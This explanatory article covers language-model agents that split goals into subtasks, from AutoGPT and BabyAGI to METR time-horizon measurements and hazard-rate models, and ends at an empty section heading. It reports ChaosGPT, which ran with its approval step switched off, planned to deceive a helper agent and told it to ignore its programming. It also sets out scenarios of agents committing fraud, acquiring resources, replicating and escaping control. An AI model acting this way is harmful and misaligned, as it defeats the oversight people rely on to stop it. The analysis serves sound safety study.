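# Language-model agents that divide a goal into subtasks: could they pursue harmful objectives on their own?

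## What is a goal-splitting agent, and what is the worry?

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to pursue a goal over many steps. A person types the goal in ordinary words. The program divides it into subtasks, tries one, reads the result and chooses what to try next. It may pass some subtasks to other running copies of the same model. Businesses use these agents for research, software engineering and customer service. The design became widely known in the spring of 2023 through two free programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, which raised the worry that a program that sets its own subtasks and keeps trying after each failure might pursue something harmful with no human directing it.

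### From predicting text to taking action

On its own, a language model only produces text. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formally defines it as a conditional distribution p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁). The model takes a stretch of text, called the context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the process. The definition includes no goal, and a model without other software around it does nothing until somebody sends it text.

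Andreas argues that a language model can pursue goals because people write for purposes, so a program that predicts their writing well has to learn something about those purposes. He illustrated this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of imaginary author. Some believed one set of propositions (the A-type), some believed a different set, and the rest believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 short documents from these authors, without telling it who had written what. A simple statistical readout of the network's internal state then identified the type of author with 98% accuracy, and when he set that state to the A-type average, the network wrote A-type propositions 89% of the time. The network could therefore write like someone with a coherent view of the encyclopedia's world, even though the network as a whole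 had no such view.

That network was tiny and the case deliberately easy, and Andreas claimed only that models simulate goal-directed behaviour in some contexts. Still, it explains why the technique in the next few paragraphs works. If the context describes a planner with a goal, a likely continuation is a plan. Developers now also train models on tasks by rewarding successful outputs, so current models do not depend on imitation alone.

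Ordinary software around the model, known as a scaffold, turns its plans into actions. The scaffold gives the model tools, such as a web browser, a program that runs code, or an email account. When the model outputs a web search command, for example, the scaffold recognises it, runs the search and adds the results to the context. The context has a maximum length, and nothing carries over from one call of the model to the next unless the scaffold puts it back. The scaffold therefore also provides memory, by saving plans and results in files or a database and retrieving them when they are relevant to the current step. An agent is the combination of model, tools and memory running in a loop.

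*Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) describes an agent using a set of states S and two functions, p and h. The function p turns the current state x into the text the model receives. The function h takes x and the model's output c and returns the next state, h(x, c), unless the program halts. One turn is then x → p(x) → c → h(x, c). Everything that persists, including the goal and the record of past failures, is stored in x. In most agents, people write h in advance. The model picks an action from a fixed set, and the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. O'Connor built an alternative in which the model writes the program that governs its next turn, including what to keep in the context and whether to call further copies of itself. Six strong models were able to work this way on hard coding tasks without being trained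 for it. The fixed loop is therefore a design choice, which matters to anyone who hopes to put safety checks in it.

### The loop of AutoGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the Edinburgh-based founder of a small company called Significant Gravitas, uploaded AutoGPT to the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023, as Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* It ran on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Stripped of detail, its loop goes like this:

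```
goal  = what the user typed
tasks = subtasks the model lists for the goal

repeat while any tasks remain:
    rank the tasks by how much they help the goal
    take the top task and ask the model for an action
    run the action with a tool
    read the result and save it in memory
    ask the model to revise the tasks, given goal and result
```

The last line matters most because it sends every result back to the model, including error messages, so the next version of the list can work around a failed action. The loop compares subtasks only with the goal. If the operator wants a spending limit, a list of forbidden actions or a person who approves each step, someone has to add it.

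Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, built BabyAGI after noticing that people were using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondering whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. A friend suggested the name. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which Nakajima did not claim to have built. A pared-down version was about a hundred lines of code. According to Kahn, Nakajima's original only wrote text about each task, and other developers then added the tools that let the program act on the internet.

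BabyAGI also shows most clearly what a "role" is in these systems. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which documents a version without tools, lists three components: one creates tasks, one puts them in order and one executes them, though only by writing text. Each is a separate prompt, or block of instructions, sent to a language model. The model's role as task creator comes mostly from the opening sentence of its prompt, which begins "You are an task creation AI" [sic].

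### Three rounds for a village hall

Suppose a village committee asks an agent to raise £20,000 to mend the hall roof, and gives it a search tool, an email account and the ability to fill in web forms.

Round one begins with four subtasks: get a price from a roofer, look for grants, plan a summer fair, and write to local firms. Grants rank highest because one grant might cover most of the sum. The agent searches the web and finds a county fund that pays up to £15,000 for repairs to community buildings. The scaffold saves the application form's address, and "apply to the county fund" moves to the top of the list.

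In round two the agent fills in the form and submits it. The website rejects it because the fund accepts applications only from registered charities and the registration number is missing. The rejection message goes back into the context, and the model adds a new subtask, "get the committee's charity number", above the application on its list.

In the third round, the agent emails the committee's treasurer, who replies with the number. The agent then moves the application back to the top of its list, and this time it submits the form successfully.

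Nobody had told the agent about charity numbers. It learned that it needed one when its attempt failed, and then wrote itself a subtask that no human had thought of. This ability makes the design useful, but it is also worrying, because the agent could have tried to fill the empty box in other ways than asking the treasurer.

By now some of the subtasks depend on others, and a list no longer shows this well. A graph does:

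```
get the roofer's price ----+
find a suitable grant -----+--> write the application --> submit it
get the charity number ----+

book a date for the fair --> print the posters
```

An arrow means "must finish before". Four subtasks can start right away. The application depends on three of them, and the posters depend on having a date. The graph also grows as the work goes on. The charity number was added only after the website rejected the form.

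*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent program that builds such graphs automatically. The program first gives each request a complexity score from 0 to 10, a weighted sum of five factors: the length of the request (weight 0.15), the number of separate requirements (0.25), and the breadth of subject, the tools needed and the depth of reasoning (0.20 each). It relies on crude cues, such as counting question marks, conjunctions and semicolons to estimate the number of requirements. A single agent handles any request that scores below a threshold. The program splits higher-scoring requests into subtasks, works out the dependencies, and runs independent subtasks in parallel and dependent ones in sequence. For a mixed graph like the village hall's, it uses a topological order, in which each subtask comes after the ones it depends on.

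### A planner, a researcher and a checker

Different agents can work at the same time on subtasks that do not depend on each other. The committee's scaffold could start three copies of the model, each with its own instructions, tools and budget. The planner has the full goal and the graph, and can submit forms and send email, but cannot search. The researcher has the search tool, a limit of fifteen searches and one question at a time. The checker receives finished drafts, the source material and an instruction to look for mistakes.

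When this team runs the same appeal, the planner asks the researcher for grants that are open this month and cover roof repairs, with their eligibility rules and deadlines. The researcher returns three. The planner drafts an application to the county fund and sends it to the checker with the fund's rules. The checker reports that the charity number is missing and that the price does not match the roofer's quotation. The planner emails the treasurer before submitting anything, which this time avoids the rejection that came in round two of the earlier run.

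Real systems look much like this. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans an inquiry, saves the plan to memory in case the agent exceeds its context length, and starts subagents that search in parallel. When the lead agent judges that it has enough information, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources. The lead and its subagents need not be exact copies. In Anthropic's main comparison, a larger model led and smaller ones searched, and this team beat a single agent running the larger model by 90.2% on the company's internal research tests.

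Much of this advantage may come from spending more computation on the problem, which splitting makes easy to arrange, rather than from teamwork. On a public test of finding obscure facts online, the amount of text the agents processed alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Teams processed about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. Anthropic added that most coding work had fewer parts that could run in parallel.

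Delegation also creates its own problems. Early versions of the system started fifty subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave vague instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. O'Connor's experiments suggest that skill at delegating is separate from general ability but improves fast. Left to themselves on coding tasks, his agents tried to delegate only twice, and both attempts probably harmed the work. In games that required managing several copies working at once, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 9 of 24 trials, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 22 of 24.

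Two properties of these teams affect safety. A copy sees only its own instructions, so a researcher asked for the treasurer's home address may have no way to tell whether it will be used to send a thank-you card or to cause harm. A checker running on the same model as the planner may also miss the same errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, calls these correlated failures. It also warns that one agent's errors can spread to the rest, though it found little evidence of either problem from systems in real use.

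### The feared scenario

The worry is that an agent with a harmful objective would divide it into subtasks. Some would serve the objective directly, and others would keep the agent running, such as getting money, opening accounts, renting computers and starting more copies of itself. If one route failed, the agent would try another, and if somebody shut down one copy, the rest would carry on. Eventually, people would be unable to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "loss of control", meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them before control is lost.

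An agent can do harm without humans losing control of it. For example, it might break into one company or steal from one person, and its operators might then switch it off. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on power-seeking by AI systems, defines loss of control as a condition in which humans cannot reliably steer or stop the system. It does not count single unsanctioned actions in controlled tests as loss of control. Such actions can still be evidence about it, because they show tendencies that would matter more in a system with greater abilities and more freedom to act.

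In the simplest case, a user gives the agent a harmful objective. For example, a user could tell it to run a fundraising appeal for a hall that does not exist and keep the money. Within weeks of AutoGPT's release, Kahn was warning of automated fraud and cyberattacks, and one user had already launched "ChaosGPT", an AutoGPT agent with instructions to destroy humanity. In such cases a human supplies the aim, and the agent does the rest without human direction. The user's motive may not be greed or malice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions people who believe that humans should have less control over AI, and people so attached to an AI system that they want its restrictions removed.

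An agent can also adopt a harmful objective as a means of completing a harmless task. In the county fund example, the agent could have filled the empty box on the form with another charity's registration number, copied from a public register. The form would still have gone through in round three, without the wait for the treasurer, but the committee that wanted a roof would have had a fraudulent application made in its name. The theoretical version of this concern is broader. Money, access and information help with almost any goal, so an agent with an innocent goal may have reason to gather far more of them than its user intended. Researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals.

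The objective can also come from training. Developers reward outputs that score well, but the score is an imperfect measure of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A model can also learn the wrong goal even when the score correctly reflects what developers want. Researchers trained an agent in a video game to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still played competently but ignored the coin and went to the old place.

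The distinction between a means and a product of training is not sharp, since training also shapes which means a model will use. A rough test is to change the task. If the agent stops using the borrowed charity number once it has an honest way to get the grant, the dishonesty was a means. If an agent pursues the same thing whatever its users ask for, training is the more likely source. Plain errors belong in none of these groups. In Kahn's example, an agent buys something its user never intended, which may cost money, but the agent need not have had a harmful objective.

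Wherever the objective comes from, the scenario requires four things at once. First, the agent must be able to carry a plan through many steps and setbacks. Researchers measure this ability by the length of task an agent can complete (its "time horizon"). Second, the agent must be willing to pursue the objective, whether it is obeying a user with bad intentions or came up with the objective itself. Third, it needs money, accounts and computers to keep going, and perhaps the ability to set up new copies of itself without help. Fourth, the defences must fail. These include isolated test environments (sandboxes), monitoring of agents' actions, identity checks at banks and cloud providers, and the ordinary security of whatever the agent is attacking.

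Other writers divide the requirements differently. *SysAdmin* names two, strong capabilities and the propensity to use them to take control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds the deployment setting: how critical it is, what the system can access from there and what it has permission to do. Treating resources and defences separately is useful here because the evidence on each is quite different.

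The four conditions are not independent, so multiplying their separate probabilities would not give the chance of all four occurring together. To use invented figures, if each had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be one in ten thousand. But an agent skilled enough to carry out a long intrusion could probably also steal the resources it needs and get past many safeguards. If competence always brought resources and a way past the safeguards, only competence and willingness would remain as separate conditions, and the chance would be one in a hundred. The link between conditions can also lower the chance, because developers can put tighter safeguards around their more capable models.

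## What happened when early agents were told to do harm?

On 5 April 2023, six days after AutoGPT appeared, one of its users posted a roughly 25-minute video titled "ChaosGPT: Empowering GPT with Internet and Memory to Destroy Humanity". It showed a modified copy of AutoGPT working toward that aim. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, the user gave the agent the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The user also gave it five goals: wipe out humanity, gain global dominance, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and become immortal.

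IFLScience's *An AI Program Is Currently Trying To Destroy Humanity* lists each goal with its short explanation. The agent was to accumulate as much power and as many resources as possible under the goal of global dominance, and to secure its own survival and replication under the goal of immortality. Researchers worry that an agent might adopt instrumental goals like these unprompted, but ChaosGPT could not have shown that because its user wrote them into the instructions.

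AutoGPT normally stopped after each action and waited for approval. Its user manual, *Auto-GPT*, explains that typing "y" approved one command, "y -N" approved the next N commands, and "n" ended the program. ChaosGPT's user switched this check off by running the program in "continuous mode". The developers advised against this mode because the agent might run forever or take actions that its user would not have approved.

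### Searches, a refusal and two tweets

At each step, AutoGPT had the model write out its thoughts, its reasoning, a plan and a criticism of itself, so viewers could follow along. Futurism described the first round, in which the model planned to search Google for "most destructive weapons", write an article about the results, and work out how to use the weapons in the long term. In its self-criticism, the model wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents. The search led to a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb that the Soviet Union tested in 1961.

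ChaosGPT then started a helper agent running on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and asked it to research deadly weapons. The helper replied that it was focused only on peace. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) recounted that ChaosGPT planned to deceive the helper and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google on its own.

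The agent also turned to Twitter. According to The Decoder, it wrote that getting such a weapon required power, that manipulating people was the way to get power, and that Twitter allowed large-scale manipulation without breaking the law. The first tweet from its account was about the Tsar Bomba. Fifteen minutes later, the account posted that humans were so destructive that "we must eliminate them". Sources differ on whether the agent tried Twitter before or after the helper refused.

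When Vice wrote about the experiment, its only effect had been those two tweets, from an account with 19 followers. The account later passed 7,000 followers, probably in large part because of the press coverage. By 9 April the agent was replying to strangers and promising supporters a reward under its rule. No report on the experiment describes the agent obtaining a weapon, money or an ally.

It is also unclear which model ran ChaosGPT. The Decoder says it was GPT-3.5. IFLScience and Futurism mention GPT-4, but only in describing AutoGPT in general. The video's description, according to Know Your Meme's *ChaosGPT*, mentions a modified AutoGPT and OpenAI's official service but names no model. AutoGPT had a setting that made it use GPT-3.5 for everything. Its standard prompt also offered GPT-3.5 helpers for simple tasks, as the forum post *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt* shows, so the helper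 in the video doesn't show which model ran the main loop. The Decoder may have mistaken the helper's model for the main one. If ChaosGPT did run on GPT-3.5, its failure is weak evidence of what the best model of the time could do.

### Willingness and ability

The experiment showed most clearly that people are willing to give an agent a harmful goal. Within a week of AutoGPT's release, somebody had asked it to exterminate humanity, turned off the step that required human approval, and filmed what happened. Futurism found the human motives more worrying than anything the AI had managed to do.

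The model's willingness is harder to judge. It did not refuse the goals, and it tried to talk another agent out of a safeguard, a subtask no human had written. But the prompt had cast it as a manipulative villain and listed manipulation among its goals. A program that continues text well would probably play that part, much as Andreas's small network wrote in the voice of whichever author the context suggested. The helper, presumably not given the villain's role, declined to research weapons. If The Decoder is right about the model, GPT-3.5 planned the end of humanity in one context and refused to help in another. Willingness would then depend heavily on the instructions, which is a problem if the person writing them means harm.

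The experiment showed much less about ability. It was a single run of a modified program, with nothing to compare it with. The agent could search, save files and post messages, but none of its subtasks brought it measurably closer to any of the five goals. It also did not get far enough to test society's defences. The only safeguard it is known to have encountered was the helper's refusal, which it did not overcome. The agent needed OpenAI's servers for every step, so the company could have stopped it by closing one account.

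### Why the agents of 2023 got stuck

Agents with harmless goals were failing too. Many got caught in loops, where an agent would attempt a subtask, lose track of the attempt and repeat it. AutoGPT's commands included "do nothing", and one user complained that agents kept choosing it. Developers blamed poor memory. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the limited length of the context, which could make an agent "go off the rails" once the earlier steps no longer fit.

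Saving results to files was meant to solve this, but the agent still had to retrieve the right file at the right time. A 2023 encyclopedia entry, *Auto-GPT*, notes that the program usually could not recall how it had completed a task and often forgot to use helpful code it had written. In the village hall example, such an agent might find the county fund in round one and search for grants again by round five.

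According to the same entry, AutoGPT divided tasks poorly and had trouble understanding how goals overlap. For example, it might have treated the charity number and the grant application as unrelated jobs. Users also complained that agents went off on tangents. ChaosGPT's plan to write an article about weapons looks like an example, since it resembles progress without advancing the agent's goal.

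Self-assessment made all these problems worse. AutoGPT's prompt told the model to "continuously review and analyze" its actions, but the same model that made the mistakes was also reviewing them. If it accepted a wrong result, that result went into memory and later steps relied on it.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, the job takes 50 steps, and any uncorrected error ruins it. If errors are independent, the chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If the agent catches and repairs half its errors, the chance rises to 0.975⁵⁰, or about 28%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to about 78%. Real errors are not independent, because whatever misled the model the first time may mislead it again when it checks. Even so, compounding errors help explain why an agent could look impressive for five minutes and still fail to finish a long task, and why fairly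 small gains in reliability can make a big difference on such tasks.

Failed runs were also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per thousand input tokens and $0.06 per thousand output tokens. A run of 50 steps, each using 6,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would cost $10.50 even if the agent made no progress.

Some users found AutoGPT helpful for market research. It was less dependable on tasks with a definite answer. For example, when Will Knight, a journalist at Wired, asked it for a public figure's email address, it failed to find the right one.

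### The case for weak agents early

That April, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a regular commentary on AI, said AutoGPT had accomplished nothing, then revised this to some market research that GPT-4 could mostly have done without it. He called the program harmless for now and expected neither major achievements nor a string of major incidents in the short term. He expected such agents to become much more robust and "a lot scarier" with the next generation of models.

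He was sure that people would give agents destructive goals, because someone already had. He wrote that ChaosGPT should at least partly answer why an AI would want to destroy humanity: humans would tell it to. He also worried about well-meant goals, such as ending world hunger, if the easiest way to achieve them was to take control away from people.

Two readers tested this second worry. The first asked GPT-3 four times whether an AI assistant told to end cancer had satisfied the request by killing all life on Earth, and counted two of the answers as a technical yes. The second put the question to ChatGPT running GPT-4. All four answers condemned the solution, though some granted that it technically met the goal. When the reader had the model reduce each answer to a yes or a no, all four were no. These results are weak evidence against the idea that a more capable model would take its instructions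 more literally, since they consist of eight answers to one hypothetical question, and judging a plan is easier than carrying one out safely.

Mowshowitz thought that ideally people would not turn language models into agents at all, but that they obviously would. His main argument was that it was better to start with weak models, so that agents would improve gradually and people would see warning signs while mistakes were still survivable. If nobody built agents until models were extremely capable, the first agents would be powerful from the start, and their first serious failure might be a catastrophe. He called the unused potential that would build up in the meantime an "agent overhang". He wanted experiments at every stage to find out how much damage agents could do, including tests of whether one could take over an online game world.

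One reader objected that Mowshowitz's only evidence that people would not hold back was AutoGPT. The reader argued that nobody had seriously asked them to, and that AI safety researchers had put up little resistance. This is a fair criticism of Mowshowitz's evidence, although the rush to copy and extend AutoGPT suggests that asking would not have been enough.

The argument also assumes that people will act on warnings, which Mowshowitz himself doubted. He predicted that safety testers would find things in the next models that everyone had previously considered reasons not to release them, and that developers would add some safeguards, loosen their standards and release the models anyway. If he was right, nobody would act on the warnings from weak agents, while developers would learn how to build stronger ones.

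### Constantin's objection

Other observers doubted that AutoGPT was an early version of anything dangerous. In her April 2023 essay *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, Sarah Constantin accepted that a sufficiently powerful, goal-driven AI would threaten human survival, that it would be very difficult to stop, and that it was physically possible to build. But she did not expect one in the 2020s and thought one unlikely in the 2030s, because she believed existing AI lacked two things a dangerous agent would need.

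One was a causal model of the world. To choose an action as a means to a goal, an agent must work out what would happen if it took that action, and knowing which things tend to occur together is not enough. A reader who defended her gave the example that trees sway when the wind blows, but shaking a tree does not produce wind.

The other was a goal that survives a change in how the agent understands the world. Constantin pointed out that a chess engine trained on one way of representing the game generally could not transfer its skill to another. An agent in the real world keeps discovering that its categories were wrong or incomplete, and each time it has to work out what its old goal means in the new terms. She concluded that nobody knew how to build machines that pursue goals "coherently and persistently". The loops and tangents of the 2023 agents fit that conclusion well, but limited memory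 and poor reliability could also explain them.

Mowshowitz agreed that AutoGPT lacked this robustness and that this might be a fatal weakness. But he thought a better scaffold could make agents as robust as humans, given a few years of tinkering by the whole internet. He did not see how a working model of the world could leave out causes, so he expected causal understanding to come as models improved, without anyone deliberately adding it.

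Readers argued over the chess example in much the same way. One pointed out that a chess program can play from photographs of a board if someone connects it to an image-recognition network. Another answered that the chess program itself would have learned nothing, since the network and the connecting code would do the translation. Both are right, but the first point matters more for judging danger, because the harm an agent can do depends on the whole system of model and scaffold.

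Constantin also argued that most AI researchers advanced their careers by steadily improving existing methods, so the missing ideas would have to come from "rare maverick dreamer types", who might be few enough to persuade one by one to hold back. Mowshowitz was confident that she was wrong about this, because a real agent would be so valuable that people were bound to pursue it. Another reader objected that a delay of ten or twenty years is not much comfort if controlling such a system is as hard as she allowed.

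Constantin later changed her mind about much of this. In *Rethinking AI*, she no longer stood by the 2023 essay as written and expected the industry to create fully intelligent minds sooner or later. She wrote that she had "seriously underrated" the industry. For example, she had thought AI-trained robots made no business sense, but investors then put $675 million into a single robotics company.

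She kept some of her doubts about agency. She suggested that an agent might need to be aware of its own existence to robustly pursue self-protection or resources, and she did not think the models of the time had that awareness. But it may not be necessary. A scaffold can put "keep this program running" back into the context at every step, and researchers can measure how long an agent sticks to a goal without settling whether it is aware of anything.

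## How long a project can an agent carry through?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that agents can complete without help. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs to do the same task. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best agents had a 50% time horizon of about an hour.

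The number of hours measures how difficult a task is, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can run unattended. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would, partly because it can often write a whole program in one go.

### How METR gets the number

METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks.

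The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it got its score by a route that the people who set the task did not intend, a practice called reward hacking, and rescore them. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In the notation of Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours is

```
P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)
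```

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The same curve also yields horizons at other levels of reliability. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 20, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found the same rate on a larger set of tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported faster growth, with horizons doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend held, the horizon would pass 1,000 hours,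 or roughly half a year of full-time work, in mid-2028.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range of uncertainty for one model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

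Equal multiples may also not be equally hard to gain. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who extends the trend from 27 hours to 1,000 assumes that no hard stretch lies in between.

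### The half-life model

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's early results fitted a very simple rule. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting minutes in human working time. Statisticians call this chance, for a run that has not yet failed, the hazard rate. With a constant hazard rate, the chance of finishing a task of length t is

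```
P(t) = 2^(−t/h)
```

where h is again the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with h as the half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon finishes a two-hour task a quarter of the time and a four-hour task one time in sixteen. Setting P to 0.8 and solving for t gives 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the model predicts 18 minutes, close to METR's 20.

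Ord attributed this to errors compounding over a chain of subtasks, as in the earlier 50-step calculation for the agents of 2023. METR's horizon already accounts for mistakes the agent repairs during a run, so a "failure" in Ord's model is a mistake the agent did not repair.

### A 1,000-hour project

As an illustration, suppose that an agent has a 27-hour horizon, that the half-life model holds, and that a project would take a skilled person 1,000 hours. If the agent attempts the project in one run, its chance of success is 2^(−1000/27), or about 7 in a trillion.

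Suppose the agent splits the project into 100 independent subtasks of 10 hours each. It completes each with probability 2^(−10/27), or 77%. Splitting alone doesn't improve the odds, because the chance of 100 successes in a row is still 7 in a trillion. But if the agent notices every failure and can attempt each subtask up to five times, it fails all five attempts at a given subtask only about 6 times in 10,000. The whole project then succeeds about 94% of the time, and retries add only about 29 attempts on average to the original 100.

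How long a project an agent can carry through depends heavily on how reliably it notices its own failures. Suppose that one failure in ten goes unnoticed and that a single wrong result spoils the project. Each attempt at a subtask then succeeds about 77% of the time, fails and is noticed about 20% of the time, and fails unnoticed about 2% of the time. If the agent retries after every failure it notices, each subtask comes out right 97% of the time, but the chance that a project of 100 subtasks succeeds is only about 5%. If the agent missed only one failure in a hundred, that chance would be 71%.

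The example generously assumes that the subtasks are independent. METR would not count such a project as a 1,000-hour task, just as it does not count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. Real projects usually include both independent subtasks and ones that depend on earlier work.

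Retrying also helps only when the agent can do the subtask and failed by chance. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If one subtask in a hundred were beyond an agent's ability, a project of 100 subtasks would have a 63% chance of containing at least one. However, an agent that recognises such a subtask can sometimes plan around it, as the village-hall agent did when the website rejected its form.

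An agent pursuing a harmful objective covertly often cannot retry after someone catches it. A failed login, for example, may alert the target, who then closes the account and changes the passwords. If each failed attempt had a one-in-twenty chance of exposing and ending the project, the 94% chance of success in the example would fall to 22%, even with perfect checking. If the first failure always exposed and ended the project, the chance would return to 7 in a trillion. But someone running many copies may need only one to succeed. Fifty independent projects with a 5% chance each would produce at least one success more than 90% of the time, though correlated failures among copies of one model would lower that figure.

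### Does the hazard rate stay constant?

Later work has cast doubt on the half-life model. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long people or machines last. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

```
P(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)
```

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. The hazard rate falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37, so a person with the same 50% horizon as an agent would do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones. In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate.

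The 1,000-hour project's chance of success depends heavily on the choice of curve. With k at 0.6, a single run succeeds about once in 400 attempts instead of 7 times in a trillion. Short subtasks become riskier, with the chance of completing a 10-hour one falling from 77% to 68%, because each fresh start returns the agent to the part of the curve where failure is most likely. With five tries at each subtask and perfect checking, the project succeeds 72% of the time, but that drops to about 1% if one failure in ten goes unnoticed.

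METR's own curve gives a third estimate. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, β equals 1 and the single run succeeds once in 38 attempts. The three curves therefore give the same success rate for a 27-hour task, but their estimates for a 1,000-hour task differ by a factor of billions. Ord noted that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but he leaned towards the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. He also pointed out that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. These data are not yet enough to determine how reliable agents are on very short or very long tasks.

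Zhao then showed that curves of this kind can't be used to tell whether the hazard rate falls during a task. If tasks of every length come in two sorts, and the agent has a high constant hazard rate on one and a low constant rate on the other, nearly all its successes on long tasks will be on the easier sort. The average hazard rate will then seem to fall with length, even though the rate stays constant during each task. Zhao proved that METR's curve with β at or below 1 can always arise from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, and that it is equally compatible with a rising hazard rate.

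Repeated runs of the same task give more information about whether the hazard rate is constant within it. If it is, succeeding four times at one task is as hard as succeeding once at a similar task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary one. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found a larger fraction, between two-fifths and a half. In Zhao's own tests, on pairs of runs, the data did not clearly support a falling hazard rate for any model. For the five frontier models in METR's first release, the tests favoured a rate that does not fall, given several assumptions that the data cannot verify. On METR's larger set of tasks, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

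Zhao offers two explanations. The hazard rate may really rise during a task, or the time a task takes humans may be only a loose measure of how hard it is for agents, so that an agent reliably passes some two-hour tasks and reliably fails others. The GPT-5 example fits the second explanation, as does a count by Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. In that count, all runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Retrying a failed task is therefore less likely to help.

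The best way to separate these possibilities is to vary the length of the same task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) did this with 10,664 runs. For 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the success rate fell by the same fraction with each added stretch, as a constant hazard rate predicts. In the other eight, it stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then fell sharply. The type of task mattered nearly as much as the model. Ord's original rule may therefore describe many single tasks better than METR's mixture of tasks, though the study's tasks were artificial and real projects may behave differently.

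Earlier mistakes can also make later ones more likely. *The Ineliminable Anchor* describes experiments that showed this effect in models that did not reason before answering. Researchers gave the models the plan and the knowledge they needed, leaving only the execution. When Qwen3, a Chinese model, reasoned first, its accuracy stayed fairly stable up to the hundredth turn. This suggests that the tangents and loops of 2023 were partly due to a fault that training could fix. But according to the same paper, asking a model to reconsider its work can lead it to replace correct answers with wrong ones, so more checking does not always reduce errors.

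### Agents that run shops

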